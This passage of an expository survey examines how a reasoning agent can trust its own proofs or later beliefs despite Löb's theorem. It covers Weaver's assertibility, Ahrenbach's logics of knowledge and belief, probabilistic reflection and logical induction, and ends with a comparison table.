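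He does think that someone who has actually proved □⌜φ⌝ may infer φ, and some of his earlier systems had a rule allowing this. But adding the rule produces a new system with more proofs to vouch for. Artemov describes something similar in Bryan Ford's *Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026), which can derive a consistency sentence only after Ford adds a rule that strengthens the system.

The axioms don't rule out that every sentence is assertible, which would make "Every sentence I prove is assertible" worthless. Weaver therefore proves, from outside the system, that if the axioms of S are true, S□ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The consistency of S is not enough, because if S is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, S□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

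Weaver uses assertibility to solve the four puzzles about a machine M that may act only when it has verified a sentence A. He changes the rule so that M may also act when it has proved that A is assertible. When M knows that it can prove every case of a general statement, it can prove that the statement is assertible and then act. It can also act when it knows that A is either true or provable, because A is assertible in both cases. But M still has not verified A itself. Its builders let it act anyway, relying on the safeguard, which requires S to be true.

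Handing over to a successor is harder. Weaver lets each machine act once it has proved that its goal is assertible to some degree, where degree k means that "it is assertible that" is repeated k times. The nth machine requires degree kₙ, and kₙ = kₙ₊₁ + 1 for every n. Any finite number of these equations can be true together, so the whole list is consistent, but no ordinary natural numbers satisfy all of them. The machines never run out of successors, but they have to believe something false about the natural numbers. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and doubts that there is a standard one.

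### Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach tries to keep ordinary principles of knowledge and belief by removing one of the ingredients of Löb's theorem. He proposes two logics, in which Kφ means that the agent knows φ and Bφ that it believes φ. Both have these axioms:

- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)
- B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)
- Kφ → φ
- Kφ → Bφ
- ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ)

They also have the rule of necessitation for K. Each logic adds one further axiom:

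- Reasonable belief: Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ
- Supported belief: Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ

Under reasonable belief, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. This rules out believing another relative of Moore's paradox, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Supported belief is weaker and only prevents the agent from *knowing* that it fails to know φ. Even this seems too strong, since someone may believe that her lottery ticket will lose while knowing that she doesn't know it.

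Neither logic has an introspection axiom for knowledge or for belief. Ahrenbach considers the stronger principle Bφ → BKφ, but rejects it because, together with the principle that knowledge implies belief, it would imply positive introspection. Since Löb's proof needs introspection, he concludes that both logics are safe.

This is right for a language without self-reference, but Ahrenbach insists that a logic for people must allow self-referential sentences. Adding such sentences makes both logics inconsistent by Montague's proof, which needs only a sentence λ equivalent to ¬Kλ, the axiom Kφ → φ and necessitation, and does not use introspection. Whittle uses the same reasoning to show that a theory cannot both prove that whatever it proves is true and prove that each of its theorems is provable.

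Ahrenbach also gives a possible-worlds model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief, but the model leaves out the self-referential sentences used to prove the theorem. In one of its worlds, p is false and the agent considers only that world possible, so the agent believes a sentence there exactly when it is true. A Löb sentence for p would be equivalent to "if I believe this sentence, then p". Since p is false, the Löb sentence would be true in that world exactly when the agent didn't believe it, which is exactly when it was false.

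The part of the logics that concerns belief alone is consistent even with self-reference. Its principles are closure, consistency and necessitation, and the earlier agent that believed it was closed and consistent satisfies all three. To keep knowledge as well, we can restrict necessitation as Alexander does, so that it does not apply to proofs that use Kφ → φ. All of Ahrenbach's axioms hold if we read both K and B as the predicate in Alexander's consistent theory. That theory also includes positive introspection, so we can avoid the inconsistency without giving it up.

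### Trusting oneself to a degree

Christiano's sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 percent" is a problem for an agent that revises its probability for the sentence whenever it learns what that probability is. In 2013, he and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, published *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which shows that an agent can assign settled probabilities to such sentences if it does not know those probabilities exactly.

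Let P(φ) be the probability an agent gives to φ, where φ may itself mention P. The probabilities are *coherent* if logical truths get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The paper's reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and within any narrower interval around 0.7, but it need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7. The paper proves that for any consistent theory T that does not mention P, some coherent assignment gives every axiom of T probability 1 and satisfies the principle.

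Let g be Christiano's sentence, equivalent to P⌜g⌝ < ½. If P(g) were below ½, the agent would be certain of this and so would give g probability 1. If P(g) were above ½, the agent would be certain of that and so would give g probability 0. So P(g) is exactly ½. The agent is certain that P(g) is within any given distance of ½, but undecided whether it is slightly below ½.

We can compare this agent with Thomason's by reading B⌜φ⌝ as "P⌜φ⌝ = 1". If T includes Q, the agent believes arithmetic and its beliefs are closed under deduction. It also has believed soundness for every φ. If it is certain of φ, it is certain of the conditional "if I am certain of φ, then φ". If it gives φ a probability below 1, it is certain that the probability is below 1, so it is again certain of the conditional. Since a coherent agent gives 0 = 1 probability 0, Thomason's theorem implies that positive introspection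 must fail for this agent.

It fails for λ, which is now equivalent to P⌜λ⌝ < 1. If the agent gave λ a probability below 1, it would be certain that it did, and therefore certain of λ. So the agent must give λ probability 1, yet it is certain that it gives λ a lower probability, which makes it a peculiar reasoner in Smullyan's sense. But it is also certain that its probability for λ is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on, so it is wrong by less than any positive amount it can name.

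The agent cannot also be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle, at least if it is certain that its probabilities are coherent. If it were certain of both, it could work out that P(g) is not below ½, because a value below ½ would make it certain of g. It would then give g probability 0, but we have just seen that it gives g probability ½. No program can compute such an assignment of probabilities, because the assignment would separate the sentences provable in arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

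*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, shows how to build a *logical inductor*, a program that sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences each day. We read the prices as probabilities. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The defining condition is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices ignored a pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader could exploit it.

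Their self-trust theorem is about what the inductor expects of its own later prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that an efficient program can list, and let f(n) be a day later than n. (The time needed to compute f(n) must be at most polynomial in f(n).) Let pₙ be probabilities, which may depend continuously on the prices so far, and let δₙ be small positive margins, where efficient programs can again compute both. Define a weight Wₙ that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, rises steadily as the price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and is 1 from there on. Then

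Eₙ(φₙ × Wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Wₙ).

Here Eₙ is the value expected on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of at least 70 percent on the supposition that it will later give φₙ a probability above 70 percent.

The weight is gradual because of sentences like g. Suppose that φₙ is true exactly when its price on day f(n) is at most pₙ. If the weight jumped straight from 0 to 1, φₙ would provably be false whenever the weight was 1, and the inductor could not trust its later price at all. A fixed margin avoids this problem because the later price of such a sentence will be very close to pₙ, so the weight will be close to 0 and both sides of the inequality will be small.

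The inductor also comes to expect that its theory T is consistent, up to a limit on proof length. For any computable function f, the probability it gives on day n to "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. Since f can grow very fast, the inductor becomes confident that no proof of 0 = 1 exists even among proofs much longer than any it could search. But it never becomes certain that T has no such proof of any length, because it does not become certain of anything T cannot prove. If T is Peano arithmetic, the probability of "T is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

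A logical inductor can know its own program, unlike the agent that believed itself consistent through a bare predicate. It can trust its later opinions without an axiom that they are true, because it only has to trust them to a degree and with a margin. But the theorems describe long-run behavior and give no bound on the error on any particular day. If the inductor thinks its later price is very unlikely to be high, both sides of the inequality are small, and even a small error can matter. The known construction is also far too slow to use. At the dam, such a machine could eventually expect most acts that its later self thought safe to be safe, but it could not prove that none of them would cause a flood.

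### The five approaches compared

| Approach | What the agent believes about itself | What it gives up | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willard's arithmetics | Tableaux from its own axioms never lead to a contradiction. | Robinson arithmetic, since it does not believe that every two numbers have a product | Vouch for proofs that use modus ponens |
| Another description of consistency (Feferman, Artemov) | No cautious proof ends in 0 = 1, or it can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1. | With Feferman's predicate, belief in its own introspection. With Artemov's scheme, the single general statement | Conclude that no number codes an ordinary proof of 0 = 1 |
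| Weaver's assertibility | Everything it proves is assertible. | The step from "φ is assertible" to φ, and "φ or not φ" for sentences about assertibility | Conclude that what it proves is true |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Its beliefs are consistent, and whatever it knows is true. | Introspection. To be consistent with self-reference, the logics must also restrict necessitation. | With that restriction, know in general that what it knows is true |
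| Probabilities | It knows its own probabilities approximately. A logical inductor also comes to trust its later ones. | Exact introspection | Guarantee that a particular later conclusion is true |
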